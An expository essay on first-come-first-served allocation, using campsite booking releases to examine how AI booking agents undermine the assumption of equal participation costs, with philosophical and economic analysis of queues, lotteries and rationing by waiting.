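# First-Come-First-Served Allocation and the Assumption That Taking Part Costs Everyone About the Same

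## Queues, timed releases and refresh races, and what it costs to take part

First-come-first-served is a rule that gives a scarce good to eligible people in the order in which they arrive or ask. Engineers and lawyers also call it "first in, first out". It governs supermarket checkouts and university course places, and *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2014) traces it through American law. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required messages to be sent in the order they were received, with priority for government dispatches, and the Uniform Commercial Code ranks competing claims on the same collateral largely by who filed first. Part of the rule's appeal is that it is easy for the allocator, the body that owns or controls the good and sets the rule for handing it out. The allocator only has to know the order in which people came and doesn't have to measure their need or merit.

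One argument for the fairness of first-come-first-served assumes that everyone has a roughly similar, limited supply of the time and attention needed to come early, and that nobody can stand in two places at once. On these assumptions, whoever comes first has done something the others could have done too. AI agents weaken these assumptions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task, such as finding and booking a table, on a user's instruction and without step-by-step direction. It can watch a booking page all night and fill in the form in the morning while its user sleeps. How much difference that makes depends on how the order is decided, which differs between a line at a counter and a booking page.

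### What decides the order

People in a physical queue are served in order of arrival, and anyone who leaves the line goes to the back on returning. With 30 people ahead and a counter that serves 60 an hour, the wait is half an hour. As John and Millum (2020) point out in *First Come, First Served?*, a philosophical study of waiting time, a strict queue gives no weight to how long anyone has stood in it, so arriving one minute before the next person gives the same priority as arriving the night before. American kidney allocation, by contrast, gives patients points in proportion to their time on the waiting list.

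A timed release is a sale or booking window that opens at an announced moment, so that people compete to be first after it. In its pure form, nobody can line up beforehand. *The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline* (Platz and Østerdal, 2017) gives the examples of patients who phone the doctor in the morning and of the Danish tax authority, which puts the assessments of 4.5 million residents online on an announced date. The tax authority's website has an online queue to handle the rush, but the queue starts only at the release, so arriving early gains nothing. The order depends on whose request gets through soonest after the opening.

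Recreation.gov, the booking site for campgrounds on US federal land, runs releases of this kind, and its guide *Tips for Making Campsite Reservations at Popular Locations* explains how to compete in one. The camper opens an account, saves a payment card and looks up the day and hour of the sale, which is 7 a.m. Pacific time for most campgrounds. On the day, the camper logs in well before the sale, sets a clock to match the site's, opens the campground page and refreshes it at the exact moment of release. Clicking "Add to Cart" locks the chosen campsite for 15 minutes, so the first camper to click gets it if they finish checking out in that time.

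Campsites at popular places can sell out within minutes, or even seconds. *Lower Pines Campground*, the booking page for a campground in Yosemite National Park, gives the release time as 7:00 a.m. on the 15th of each month and warns that campsites typically sell out in minutes. In National Parks Traveler's *Rush To The Outdoors Has Challenged Recreation.Gov* (2021), a camper who had tried for weeks to book in Glacier National Park described pressing the button two seconds early, one second early and exactly on time. Every site, and there could be as many as 20, was gone within five seconds. Many users blamed bots, programs that book or queue automatically. The booking site's managers denied this and explained that a person who had booked the day before could extend the stay across the date about to open, so some campsites were already taken when that date opened.

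Cancellations create a refresh race, in which places appear unpredictably and whoever checks most often tends to get them. The National Park Service's *Help! I can't find a camping or lodging reservation* tells Yosemite visitors that people cancel frequently and that it is worth being "very persistent at checking". This is laborious, because it advises visitors to search one night at a time and repeat the search for each campground.

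How often someone checks matters because a place that opens up goes to whoever checks next. Suppose one person checks every *b* minutes and a rival checks more often, every *a* minutes. If both are awake, and their checks are unrelated to each other and to the moment of the cancellation, the slower checker gets there first with probability *a*/(2*b*). Someone who checks every ten minutes would beat a rival who checks every 15 seconds one time in 80.

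These forms often overlap in practice. Noda and Okada (2024), in *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects*, collect cases from the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. In Lee County, Florida, where people could walk up for a vaccination, residents camped overnight, so a physical queue formed before opening time. New York City released new appointments at around midnight, and people checked repeatedly at that time. The 15-minute hold on Recreation.gov has a similar effect. After a 7:00 release, campsites left in abandoned carts become available again from about 7:15, so campers who missed out have good reason to refresh the page then.

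### The parts of participation cost

Participation cost is the time, attention, effort and money a person spends on getting and keeping a place in the order. For the vaccine bookings, Noda and Okada list monitoring announcements, logging in early, refreshing the page, waiting in physical or virtual queues and phoning repeatedly. They compare this to an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays and only some win. The human body limits some of these four costs much more tightly than others.

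Participants first have to learn when the release is. A Yosemite camper, for example, has to find out that reservations for arrivals from 15 May to 14 June go on sale on 15 January. This takes some attention, but only once, since the camper can then put the date in a calendar. Success at this step depends more on knowing where to look than on stamina.

Being free at the time is a harder constraint, because a person can't be in two places at once. A bus driver on the early shift cannot refresh a page at 7:00. According to the National Park Service's *North Pines Campground Early Access Lottery*, people hoping to camp in Yosemite take days off work for the campsite sale.

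People have to wait in person in a physical queue and keep checking the page in a refresh race, and sleep interrupts both. A timed release requires only a few minutes of waiting beforehand, which is one reason it looks so much less burdensome than queueing outside overnight.

Completing the booking depends on how quickly a person can react, read and use a mouse. A saved payment card shortens the process, but small delays still matter a great deal. One reader of National Parks Traveler complained that the site map did not change at 10:00 Eastern time, and that by the time they had refreshed it and entered the date again, it was 10:01 and too late to book.

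Where limits like these hold, the cost of taking part is bounded, because a person has one body, limited attention and a need for sleep. No one can refresh a page 24 hours a day for weeks, or stand in line at two counters at once. But the argument about effort also needs the cost to be close to equal across people, which a upper limit doesn't guarantee. Economic models often assume this equality. Platz and Østerdal give everyone the same fixed cost *c* per unit of time in the queue, so that someone who joins at time *s* and reaches the counter at time *t* bears a cost of *c*(*t* − *s*). That is a reasonable simplification for a theorem about queueing, but whether it holds for people at a real ticket office is an empirical question.

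### Friends, scripts and agents

Physical limits don't cap how much money a person has or how many friends they can ask for help. A stand-in is a person or program that holds a place in the order for someone else, and the familiar kind is a person. The National Park Service reports that Yosemite campers recruit family and friends to try for a reservation at the same moment. This multiplies a camper's chances, but each helper still has to be awake and free at 7:00 and cannot click for 30 people at once.

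Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, describe how scalpers book appointments that consulates and licensing offices offer free of charge, then sell them. These firms use fixed scripts, programs that repeat preset steps, to monitor the booking site and take each slot as soon as it appears. They book under invented names. When they find a customer, they cancel the booking and immediately rebook the slot in the customer's name, which gets them past the identity check. Keeping the release time secret does not help the office and can even help the scalpers, since their programs monitor the site anyway.

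Scripts are fast and can run continuously, but they are rigid. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) says they "execute exactly as written" and contrasts this with the adaptability of AI agents. If the booking site moves a button or adds a question, a script may fail until someone rewrites it.

An AI agent doesn't need such a list of steps. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines agentic AI by its ability to pursue a specified goal without a pre-defined script. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems in use, includes only those that can do most of a task independently while relying on the user for critical decisions. A person who wants a restaurant table can therefore ask for one in a sentence. In a test described in The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* (October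 2026), a journalist told two agents that a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland was very hard to get into and that they could take any table that came up. One of them got a booking after repeated failures. Scripts and agents are both bots, but until recently a private person who wanted a bot had to write one or find someone who could. The National Park Service says that some visitors to Recreation.gov use programs, simple or sophisticated, to secure a single reservation, though not on a large scale.

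Alert services are a halfway case. Hipcamp, a camping company, says that its software scans the most popular campgrounds about every 15 seconds and notifies users when a site opens. It holds no place for anyone, so it is not a stand-in, and the race resumes as soon as the message arrives. In user research for the Government of British Columbia's *Camping Reservation Service*, one camper wanted to choose a site with care but was "moving as fast as I can" because other people had the same alert. The kinds of help differ in who carries each part of the cost:

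| Kind of help | Learning of the release | Being free at the time | Waiting or watching | Completing the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative | User | Friend | Friend | Friend |
| Alert service | Service | User | Service | User |
| Fixed script | User or programmer | Script | Script | Script |
| AI agent | User or agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

### Twenty places at 7:00

In a hypothetical example, a campground opens booking for 20 identical places at 7:00 on an announced morning, and 200 people want one. (Real demand can be far heavier. The National Park Service counts more than ten thousand visitors to Recreation.gov on Yosemite's sale dates.) Nobody may take more than one place, and everyone books by hand. All 200 have learned of the release, kept the hour free and sat down at a screen, and they all click at 7:00.

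Some of the 200 campers will be a fraction of a second quicker than others, but the allocator cannot tell in advance which ones and has no reason to think any of them more likely than another to be early. Under this condition of equal chances, each camper has about a 10 percent chance of getting one of the 20 places. That figure reflects what the allocator knows, so it holds even if one camper has a better connection than another, as long as nobody can say who. John and Millum rely heavily on this condition. They hold that first-come-first-served approaches the fairness of an equal lottery when every ordering of the line is equally probable, and that people who join a sufficiently just queue owe it to one another to keep its rules.

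Now some of the 200 send AI agents. One description is that they are exploiting the procedure, which means gaining an unfair advantage from a procedure that would still be fair if people used it as intended. A man who pushes into a ticket queue does this, and sending him to the back makes the queue as fair as it was before.

The other description is that agents void the procedure. To void a procedure is to remove a condition its fairness depends on, so that following the rules no longer gives winners a claim others must respect. This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a town announces free firewood by radio, and the transmitter fails in half the districts. Everyone who turns up waits their turn, but the people at the front cannot say that those who never heard the announcement had the same chance.

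If some people send agents to the 7:00 release, they may be abusing a fair procedure, or the procedure may no longer be fair. The answer matters to a camper who still clicks by hand. If the agents' users are abusing the procedure, the rule still stands, and a camper who loses to them has a complaint against them. If the procedure is no longer fair and is therefore void, that complaint is harder to make, and even a camper who gets the twentieth place by hand has no claim to it under the rule.

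## Why being first might give someone a claim

The camper who books the twentieth place will probably say that she was there first. This gives her a claim against the other 180 only if it is a reason for them to accept that the place is hers, although they wanted it just as much. Such a claim might rest on the taking of something nobody owned, the effort of coming early, the efficiency of queues, the equal chance that everyone had, or the equal standing that a queue gives to people of different rank. John and Millum examine all of these and conclude that waiting has no moral weight in itself, but that a queue already running can create duties and an allocator can have good reasons for starting one.

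### Two checkouts and a queue for Tamiflu

John and Millum begin with a case that seems to favour the person in front. A man with a full cart needs five minutes at a supermarket checkout, and the woman behind him needs one. If he goes first, he finishes after five minutes and she finishes after six, for a total of 11. If she goes first, she finishes after one minute and he finishes after six, for a total of seven. Most people in his position would be outraged if she worked this out and stepped in front of him without asking. Their anger suggests that whoever gets there first has a right to go first, even when another order would be better overall.

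In the second case, the man is waiting with the same full cart when a shopper with a few items pays at the express checkout, which he may not use. Someone who came later again finishes earlier for reasons of efficiency. The express lane also makes him wait longer, since the store could have put that cashier on an ordinary checkout. But people don't feel wronged by it. If arriving first gave a general right to go first, both shoppers would have violated it, so John and Millum conclude that something else must explain the anger in the first case.

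Bus stops also suggest that a first arrival's claim depends at least partly on local custom, since it varies between countries. In most parts of the United Kingdom, people board in the order in which they reached the stop. In many parts of the United States, a passenger who insisted on this would baffle the others.

John and Millum's last example involves no established practice. The US government announces that it will distribute a scarce supply of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, before an epidemic arrives, and gives a commission until the end of the week to choose the criteria. At the start of the week, frightened people begin queueing outside the distribution site. John and Millum doubt that queueing obliges the government to serve these people first, or that the commission must give their days of waiting any weight.

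A defender of the first-comer could reply that someone in authority intervened in each case. The store created the express lane, and the government said that rules were coming. Perhaps arriving first gives a right only until the owner of the good decides otherwise. To test this reply, we can look at goods that have no owner, the subject of John Locke's theory of property.

### First possession and desert

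Locke held in the seventeenth century that people come to own an unowned natural resource by mixing their labour with it, for example by clearing and planting a field. He added the proviso that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others". The twentieth-century philosopher Robert Nozick took this to mean that nobody can acquire a thing if doing so makes others worse off by depriving them of something they would otherwise have. For instance, nobody can acquire the Atlantic Ocean, because other people need it for trade. If the proviso is met, others have lost nothing and so have no grounds for complaint.

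John and Millum know of no published defence of a right to first-come-first-served, and they treat Locke's theory of how people come to own unowned things as the closest to one. It fails because of Locke's proviso that whoever takes something must leave enough for others. When a good is scarce, anyone who takes some leaves too little for the rest. The first camper to book at 7:00 leaves 19 places for 199 people. Even at a checkout, where everyone pays in the end, the person in front makes those behind wait longer. Campsites and restaurant tables also have owners already, and under Locke's theory those owners are free to decide how to hand them out.

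The law sometimes rewards the first taker. Perry and Zarsky cite *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, in which the court applied the rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever first takes possession of it. Post had been hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson won, although he had done less of the work. This is a problem for the view that the first-comer's claim comes from effort. Perry and Zarsky argue, however, that first-in-first-out has no single set of justifications across the law, so the rule for wild animals is little guide to how campsites should be allocated.

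People often feel they have earned something by being first, as someone might who gets up early to book a campsite. John and Millum reject this idea, using reasons from Perry and Zarsky. Waiting is often involuntary, and often there is nothing commendable about it. It may only reflect a free morning or a privileged position in society. Even if an early riser deserves something, it isn't much, and getting up a little earlier is a poor reason to give one person a life-saving drug while another goes without.

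The 7:00 release raises another problem, because all 200 campers made the same preparations, and the twentieth deserves little credit for being a fraction of a second faster than the twenty-first. If effort earns a place, the 180 who missed out earned one too. A physical queue does no better, since it also ranks people only by arrival. Arrival order could measure effort only if each minute of waiting took about the same effort from everyone, but an hour in line takes far more from someone with a bad back than from someone in good health. The argument from effort is weak even if desert should play a part in allocating scarce goods, which many ethicists, including John and Millum, doubt.

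### The duty of fair play

John and Millum explain the anger at the first checkout with the duty of fair play, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this duty, people who benefit when others follow the rules of a fair scheme must follow those rules themselves. John and Millum apply it to people queueing at a ticket machine. Everyone except the person at the front gives up the freedom to walk straight to the machine, and in return they all get their tickets with less time and trouble than if they had mobbed it. A man who slips in as one customer leaves is free riding. He doesn't have to push through a crowd, because the others are keeping order, and he makes everyone behind him wait longer. He takes advantage of the others, and he wrongs them even if the attempt gains him nothing.

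Philosophers have mostly used this duty to explain why citizens should obey the law. A serious objection to that use is that people cannot refuse some of the benefits a state provides, such as national defence, and may never have seen themselves as members of a joint scheme. The objection is much weaker for a queue, because people who don't want its benefits can stay out, and people who join to get a ticket have reason to see themselves as taking part in a joint scheme.

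Fair play also explains the other cases. The shopper in the express lane follows the store's rules, while the woman who steps in front of the man breaks them. British passengers have a shared practice of boarding in order, which many American passengers lack. At the start of the Tamiflu week, no scheme exists yet, so there are no rules to follow or break.

The allocator also has a duty, but it comes from a commitment. Announcing a rule gives people a reason to rely on it. John and Millum leave open whether breaking the commitment is wrong in itself or because it harms people by upsetting their expectations. On either view, a campground that has announced first-come-first-served has strong reason not to switch at 7:05 to giving the places to whoever would enjoy them most.

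The duty of fair play gives the camper a claim not to lose out to people who break the rules, but it doesn't show that the places should have gone to early arrivals in the first place. The duty also holds only where the queue is "sufficiently just". John and Millum set no threshold for this, but they say queues work well when the candidates have similar claims to the good and are equally well placed to compete for a spot. If a queue falls too far short of these conditions, the duty of fair play no longer requires people to follow its rules.

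### Speed, cost and the sharing of waiting time

An allocator who has not yet chosen a rule owes nobody anything for being early, so John and Millum ask what reasons there are to choose first-come-first-served. One is speed, since a lottery or a ranking by need requires a list of candidates, while a queue can start with the first person who turns up. Doctors filling intensive care beds don't know who will need one tomorrow, and the patient in front of them may not survive a delay. Speed also matters for goods that spoil, such as food, some vaccines and donated organs.

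Queues take little effort to run, too. Strangers at a buffet will form a line and settle its direction with nobody in charge. People can also see roughly how long the line for a carnival ride will take and decide whether to join it, which they couldn't do if the operator drew lots for every seat.

*Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) supports part of this with a mathematical model. In the model, a designer controls who enters and leaves a queue, the order of service and what people know, and must make people willing to join and stay. Under a mild condition, the best design admits people until the queue reaches a certain length, removes nobody and serves people in order of arrival. But the designer tells people only what it recommends they do, so the design lacks the predictability that John and Millum count as a virtue.

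John and Millum report another efficiency argument from Perry and Zarsky, that early arrival may show who wants the good most. For example, the keenest football fans are the most likely to camp outside the box office. John and Millum concede that this argument fails when some people can reach the queue more easily than others. Queueing also takes time, and Huang, Liu and Zhang (2023) show in *Born to wait?* that the opportunity cost of that time can be a significant loss in booking systems. Allen (2020) argues in *Right on Time* that whether people compete by racing or by waiting, their effort must use up the whole gain at the margin.

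Few of these advantages carry over to the 7:00 release. All 200 campers are present at once, and if the stay is months away, the campground could take their names and draw 20 of them without delaying anyone's holiday. The argument from speed is much stronger for a refresh race, because a place cancelled the night before will stay empty unless another camper takes it quickly. Either way, efficiency is a reason for the allocator to use a queue, but it doesn't give the first camper a claim against the others.

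Queues also spread waiting time more evenly than the alternatives, as John and Millum show with a kidney example. Suppose ten patients are waiting, and each day one more patient joins the list and one kidney arrives. If the allocator follows the order of arrival, everyone after the first ten patients waits ten days. With a daily lottery, some patients would get a kidney almost at once and others would wait far longer.

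In a harder version, two patients join each day but still only one kidney arrives. The table shows how many days each of the first six patients waits. In the "swap" column, the allocator gives E the kidney on day 3 and makes C wait until day 5. In the last column, the allocator holds kidneys back until each patient has waited three days.

| Patient | Joins | Order of arrival | Swap | Holding back |
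|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | Day 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | Day 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Day 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | Day 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| F | Day 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The swap leaves the total at nine days but spreads it less evenly. The mean wait is 1.5 days in both cases. John and Millum give the variance as 5.5 for order of arrival and 9.5 after the swap, but these figures are the sums of the squared differences from the mean. Dividing by the six patients gives variances of about 0.92 and 1.58, so the waits are still less equal after the swap. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved in 1962 that, among the rules that keep the total wait as low as possible, order of arrival makes the waits most equal. Holding kidneys back makes the waits perfectly equal but makes everyone except F worse off.

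The argument assumes that each day of waiting harms every patient equally and that sharing out the wait is what matters. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, argue that the second assumption is true only of some shortages. In a bottleneck, everyone gets the good eventually. When Yosemite required reservations, everyone who had one got in that day, even if they spent an hour or more at the entrance. In scarcity, some people never get the good, and the allocator can only share out the chances of getting it. The National Park Service allows 503 private rafting trips through the Grand Canyon each year, and in 2015 it received over 20,000 applications. Hersch and Rowe recommend queues for bottlenecks and lotteries for scarcity.

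The 7:00 release is more like the rafting trips. Whoever wins, 20 people have a place and 180 don't, so no order of service makes the outcome more equal than any other. A camper who misses out on June can try again for July, and Hersch and Rowe accept that a case can look like scarcity over a short period and like a bottleneck over a longer one. But a timed release, unlike a kidney list, doesn't keep anyone's place from one day to the next, so a camper who has lost five releases in a row starts the sixth in the same position as someone who has never tried before.

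### Equal chances

A queue may give everyone the same chance even if it can't make the outcome more equal. In John and Millum's example, there is a refreshments table outside a meeting room, and the first people out get their tea first. The organisers don't know where people will sit and have no reason to expect anyone in particular to be slow, so as far as they know, the queue meets the condition of equal chances.

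A rule can meet this standard and still favour the same people every time. Suppose the good goes to whoever's name comes first alphabetically. An allocator who has not seen the names can't say who will win, and John and Millum accept that a single use of such a rule could be perfectly fair. But Andrea will beat Bathsheba every time the rule is used, whereas she is no more likely than Bathsheba to win a coin toss. A second feature of a good procedure is therefore that its result does not depend on people's fixed characteristics.

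A queue can have this feature too, but only if fixed characteristics make no difference to who hears about it or who can act on the news, and people end up in the order in which they decided to join. John and Millum imagine a short-staffed hospital that gives each inpatient a button to press for non-urgent help, with nurses answering calls in the order they come in. If every patient can press the button easily, none of them is at a disadvantage. To address the worry that some patients press more slowly than others, John and Millum add a fanciful version in which brain sensors detect when a patient decides to call.

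The second feature matters when some campers have AI agents. Suppose 20 of the 200 campers send agents, which take all 20 places, and the campground knows this but doesn't know who the 20 are. As far as it can tell, each camper has a 10 percent chance (20/200) of being one of them, the same as when everyone booked by hand. The chances are therefore still equal in the allocator's sense, although the 180 people clicking by hand cannot win. But the result now depends on who has an agent. Having an agent is less fixed than a surname, but it lasts from one release to the next, so the same 20 people can win again next month. After a few releases, the campground could recognise their names in its records, and the chances would no longer be equal even in the allocator's sense.

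Hersch and Rowe make a related objection to the refreshments table. Anyone who badly wants tea can sit near the door or leave early, while the organisers go on believing that everyone's chances are equal. A standard based on what the allocator knows also gives the allocator a reason not to find out more. They describe a daycare centre that ran a camp during school breaks. Parents didn't know when the registration email would arrive, and the centre gave out places in order of reply, so parents who worked at a computer had a clear advantage.

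But even if the centre didn't know which parents had desk jobs, it could easily have worked out that some did. An allocator who wants to rely on equal chances should have to make a reasonable effort to check that people have them. John and Millum accept that queues sometimes favour the privileged, so they come close to this requirement when they ask allocators to pay careful attention to how a scheme may favour some groups. The centre switched to a lottery while Hersch and Rowe's article was under review.

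### The case for a real lottery

Some philosophers think no amount of checking would be enough, because they accept what Tim Henning has called the lottery requirement. On this view, when people have equal claims to a good and not all of them can have it, fairness requires an actual lottery that gives each of them an equal chance. John Broome's theory of fairness gives one reason. According to *Treating Broome Fairly* (Piller 2017), Broome thinks that fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. When the good can't be divided and the allocator doesn't want to waste it, a lottery can still give everyone the same chance, which Broome regards as a substitute for satisfying their claims. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager argue that only a lottery with equal probabilities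 can divide a good this way, giving each of two candidates half a chance.

On this view, the allocator's ignorance doesn't make a procedure fair. If a rule gives the good to the person whose birthday is closest to today, the allocator may not know who that is, but the birthdays are already fixed, so one candidate has a chance of 1 and the others 0. A timed release might be similar if the speed of each camper's hand and connection already determines the result before 7:00.

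John and Millum answer with a dilemma. If a coin toss has a real probability of one half, one that doesn't just reflect our ignorance, then other physical events can have real probabilities too, including the order in which people hear of a queue and reach it. In some possible cases, such as when everyone starts at the same distance and moves at the same speed, every order would be equally likely, and first-come-first-served would meet the lottery requirement. If the coin toss has no such probability, it doesn't meet the requirement either, and defenders of lotteries would have to say that settling equal claims with a coin is unfair, which John and Millum consider absurd.

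This is a good reply to the claim that only a lottery could be fair, but it doesn't answer a more practical argument. People design lotteries so that nobody can influence the result, whereas it depends on circumstances whether anyone can influence a queue. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one if there is reason to suspect that the natural one is biased.

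Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, defend natural lotteries for allocating hospital ventilators. A patient's place in the queue depends mostly on when they caught the virus and how the disease developed, which Perry and Zarsky consider about as random as a draw. The comparison is plausible because hardly anyone chooses when to fall seriously ill. A timed release or a refresh race is much less like a lottery, because people choose when to refresh a booking page and prepare for the moment of release.

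### Equal standing

A queue can also express the equal standing of the people in it. John and Millum note that most medical specialists in the United States can decide whom to see first, so a dermatologist can fit in a golfing friend the next day. The dermatologist can't do this if everyone has to join the same line. They also quote the geographer Stuart Corbridge's account of government offices in rural eastern India. Poor women waited there for hours in the sun or rain, sometimes going without lunch to keep their places, while local political bosses walked in and demanded to see the highest official. Corbridge took this to mean that members of the upper castes refused to recognise the equality that standing in line would imply.

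The philosopher David Wasserman has argued that lotteries can express equal standing too, so the equal standing that queues express is more a reason to prefer them to favouritism than to lotteries. However, in a pilot study that Perry and Zarsky cite in the COVID-19 article, members of less wealthy neighbourhoods favoured queues over lotteries for hospital admission. Their preference may have nothing to do with what a queue expresses, but it suggests that poorer people don't always see queues as rigged against them.

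### Which grounds need equal costs

The argument that people who arrive early deserve the good depends directly on the assumption that taking part is about equally burdensome for everyone, because an early place shows greater effort only if each minute is a similar burden. The argument that early arrival shows who wants the good most depends on the same assumption. So does the argument about sharing out waiting time, since equal waits are equal burdens only if waiting is equally bad for everyone.

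The argument from equal chances depends less directly on whether taking part is about equally hard for everyone. If 200 people all reach their screens by 7:00, they may have the same chance even if getting there was much harder for some. But someone who would lose a day's pay is less likely to be there, and if such differences persist, the same people will keep missing out. The duty of fair play also depends on how hard it is for different people to take part, because the duty holds only if the queue is sufficiently just.

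The arguments from speed, low running costs, the allocator's duty to keep its word and equal standing do not depend on taking part costing everyone the same. Equal standing requires everyone to follow the same procedure, whatever it costs them. First possession doesn't depend on equal costs either, but it fails for scarce goods anyway. Most of the arguments that hold when costs are unequal are reasons for an allocator to set up a queue or stick to one. The allocator's commitment does give the camper in twentieth place a claim, but only against the campground, since the other 180 campers promised her nothing.

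## What the cost of waiting does: price, filter and limit

When a campground sets its fee so low that more people want places than it has, something other than money has to determine who gets them. Under first-come-first-served, that is largely time. Economists have written about this since the early 1970s and treat the wait as a second price, in hours, on top of the fee. Like a money price, it deters some people and shows how much others want a place. But the campground receives the fee, while nobody receives the hours campers spend in line.

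### The wait as a price

*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) deals with goods whose money price cannot rise to meet demand. According to the essay *Rationing By Racing*, the theory is that when people can't bid for these goods with money, they bid with time instead. Someone who earns $25 an hour and would pay $50 for the good should be willing to wait two hours for it.

More generally, a person joins the line if

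*v* − *p* ≥ *w* × *t*,

where *v* is what the good is worth to that person, *p* is its money price, *w* is what an hour of their time costs them and *t* is the wait they expect, in hours. The left side is the benefit of getting the good, and the right side is the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose the campground hands out the 20 campsites at a counter that opens at 7:00, and people may line up beforehand. A site is worth $60 above its fee to each of the 200 campers, and an hour of waiting costs each of them $20, so nobody will wait more than three hours. If the twentieth person in line could get a site by arriving at 5:00, she would spend $40 of time for a benefit of $60. Someone still at home could take her place by coming at 4:55 and do almost as well. A third camper could come at 4:50, and so on, until the line forms at 4:00 and the wait costs the full $60.

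Together, the 20 winners have then spent 60 hours in line, worth $1,200, to get places worth $1,200 to them. They are no better off than the 180 who did not line up. Like a higher fee, the wait has reduced the number of people for whom coming is worthwhile to 20, the number of places. Alderman (1987), in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*, estimated a model of this kind, in which waiting time balances demand and supply as a flexible price would. A higher fee, however, would have given the campground $1,200.

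This loss doesn't necessarily shrink when competing costs less. In the Oklahoma land rushes, thousands of people raced to claim homesteads. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* adapts Barzel's theory to racing and tests it on more than 73,000 claims. Where racing cost less, people raced faster, so competition used up what they might otherwise have saved.

### An auction that nobody collects

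In the campsite example, every camper values a place equally. When campers value places differently, the wait also determines who gets one. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman analysed this case in 1982 and called the line a "waiting-line auction". It resembles a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. In a line for a fixed opening time, the wait a newcomer faces starts long and shrinks as the opening approaches, and whoever joins first accepts the longest wait.

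*Cued to Queue* (Hirsch and Tang, 2025) uses the example of a food pantry that will give out 50 parcels at noon. Each person decides when to come by weighing a better chance of getting a parcel against a longer wait. If an hour of waiting costs everyone the same and nobody learns how long the line is, the people who value a parcel most come earliest and get one. A line can therefore sort people by how much they want the good, but they have to spend time waiting to show it.

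Whether a waiting line sorts people well enough to justify the time they spend in it depends on how much their values differ. *Lottery Rather than Waiting-Line Auction* (Koh, Yang and Zhu, 2006) compares a waiting line with a random draw, which wastes no time but ignores how much anyone wants the good. Its formula for values spread evenly between zero and some maximum can be applied to the campsites. Suppose the 200 campers' values for a place are spread evenly from $0 to $120 above the fee, an average of $60. Drawing 20 names would produce an expected total benefit of $1,200.

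A line would give the places to the 20 keenest campers, who value them at about $2,275 in all. The twenty-first keenest values a place at about $107, so each winner has to wait long enough to keep that camper out. With time valued at $20 an hour, that means more than five hours. The winners' total waiting time is worth about $2,150, which leaves a benefit of about $125, roughly a tenth of what the draw produces.

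The result reverses if most people barely want the good and a few want it very much. Choosing at random then does real harm because it will probably miss those few, while a line gets the good to them with fairly little waiting because they have little competition. Koh and colleagues find that the line and the draw are equally good if values follow an exponential distribution, and that the line is better in a related family of distributions with thicker tails. But the draw usually does better across the distributions they study.

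Information about the line can change how well it sorts. If people learn that 45 of the 50 parcels are already taken, many who had planned to come later may rush to join at once, and chance decides who gets the last five. Hirsch and Tang show that such news makes the sorting worse but can also shorten the waits. The shorter waits matter more when values are spread evenly, so people are better off on the whole, but the worse sorting matters more when the distribution of values has a thick tail. A timed release resembles a rush for all 20 places at once, so it also sorts somewhat less well but reduces waiting.

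Sorting is harder still when the good becomes available in a continuous stream and not all at one opening, because arrival times are then a poor signal of value, as Lui (1985) points out. For example, someone who gets a cancelled campsite booking may have checked all week because they want it badly, or may have looked once and been lucky.

### Ten minutes each at 7:00

The campground can prevent the line from forming at 4:00 by moving it online and letting nobody queue before 7:00. Suppose again that each place is worth $60 above its fee to each of the 200 campers, and that each camper spends ten minutes logging in, setting a clock and clicking. Together they spend about 33 hours, worth $667 at $20 an hour. This wastes a little over half of the $1,200 benefit, while the line at the counter wasted all of it.

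The cost also falls on different people. At the counter, the 20 winners did all the waiting, because anyone who saw 20 people ahead could go home. Online, the 180 campers who get nothing bear $600 of the $667 total. Taking part still makes sense for each of them beforehand, because a 10 percent chance of a $60 benefit is worth $6 and ten minutes cost $3.33.

The saving can disappear, however. If word spreads and more people try, each has a smaller chance, but trying remains worthwhile until there are 360 campers. Each camper's chance is then worth $3.33, which is what the ten minutes cost, and together the campers spend $1,200 of time on places worth $1,200. The saving also disappears with 200 campers if they all come to think they need 18 minutes of preparation to keep up with the others.

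Banning early queues doesn't stop people from crowding in at the opening either. Platz and Østerdal assume such a ban in their model and find that, of all the rules that keep the server busy whenever someone is waiting, first-come-first-served leaves people worst off and serving the latest arrival first leaves them best off. Serving the latest arrival first gives people less reason to arrive right at the opening. Everyone is eventually served in this model, so it fits the Danish tax website better than the campground, but in both cases rewarding the earliest arrival encourages the rush.

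### Who wins when time costs differ

So far an hour has cost every camper $20. If time costs differ, the longest wait a person will accept is the benefit divided by the cost of an hour, and the order can change completely. Suppose that one place is left at the counter and three people want it:

| Camper | Benefit above the fee | Cost of an hour | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $120 | $80 | 1.5 hours |
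| Shop assistant | $60 | $20 | 3 hours |
| Pensioner | $30 | $5 | 6 hours |

The pensioner can win by arriving just before 4:00, the earliest the shop assistant would be willing to come, which costs him about $15 of time. In an auction for money, the lawyer would win with a bid just above $60, and the pensioner would drop out first.

The pensioner would pay the least, but that alone doesn't make the line's result a mistake. If he has little money to spare, his $30 may show more desire than a lawyer's $120. Woodcock (2018), in *The Efficient Queue and the Case Against Dynamic Pricing*, objects to raising prices when demand surges because doing so rations by ability to pay, which he considers unjust and potentially inefficient. But a line rations partly by ability to wait. The pensioner may be willing to wait six hours because he badly wants to go camping, or only because he has nothing else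 to do that morning.

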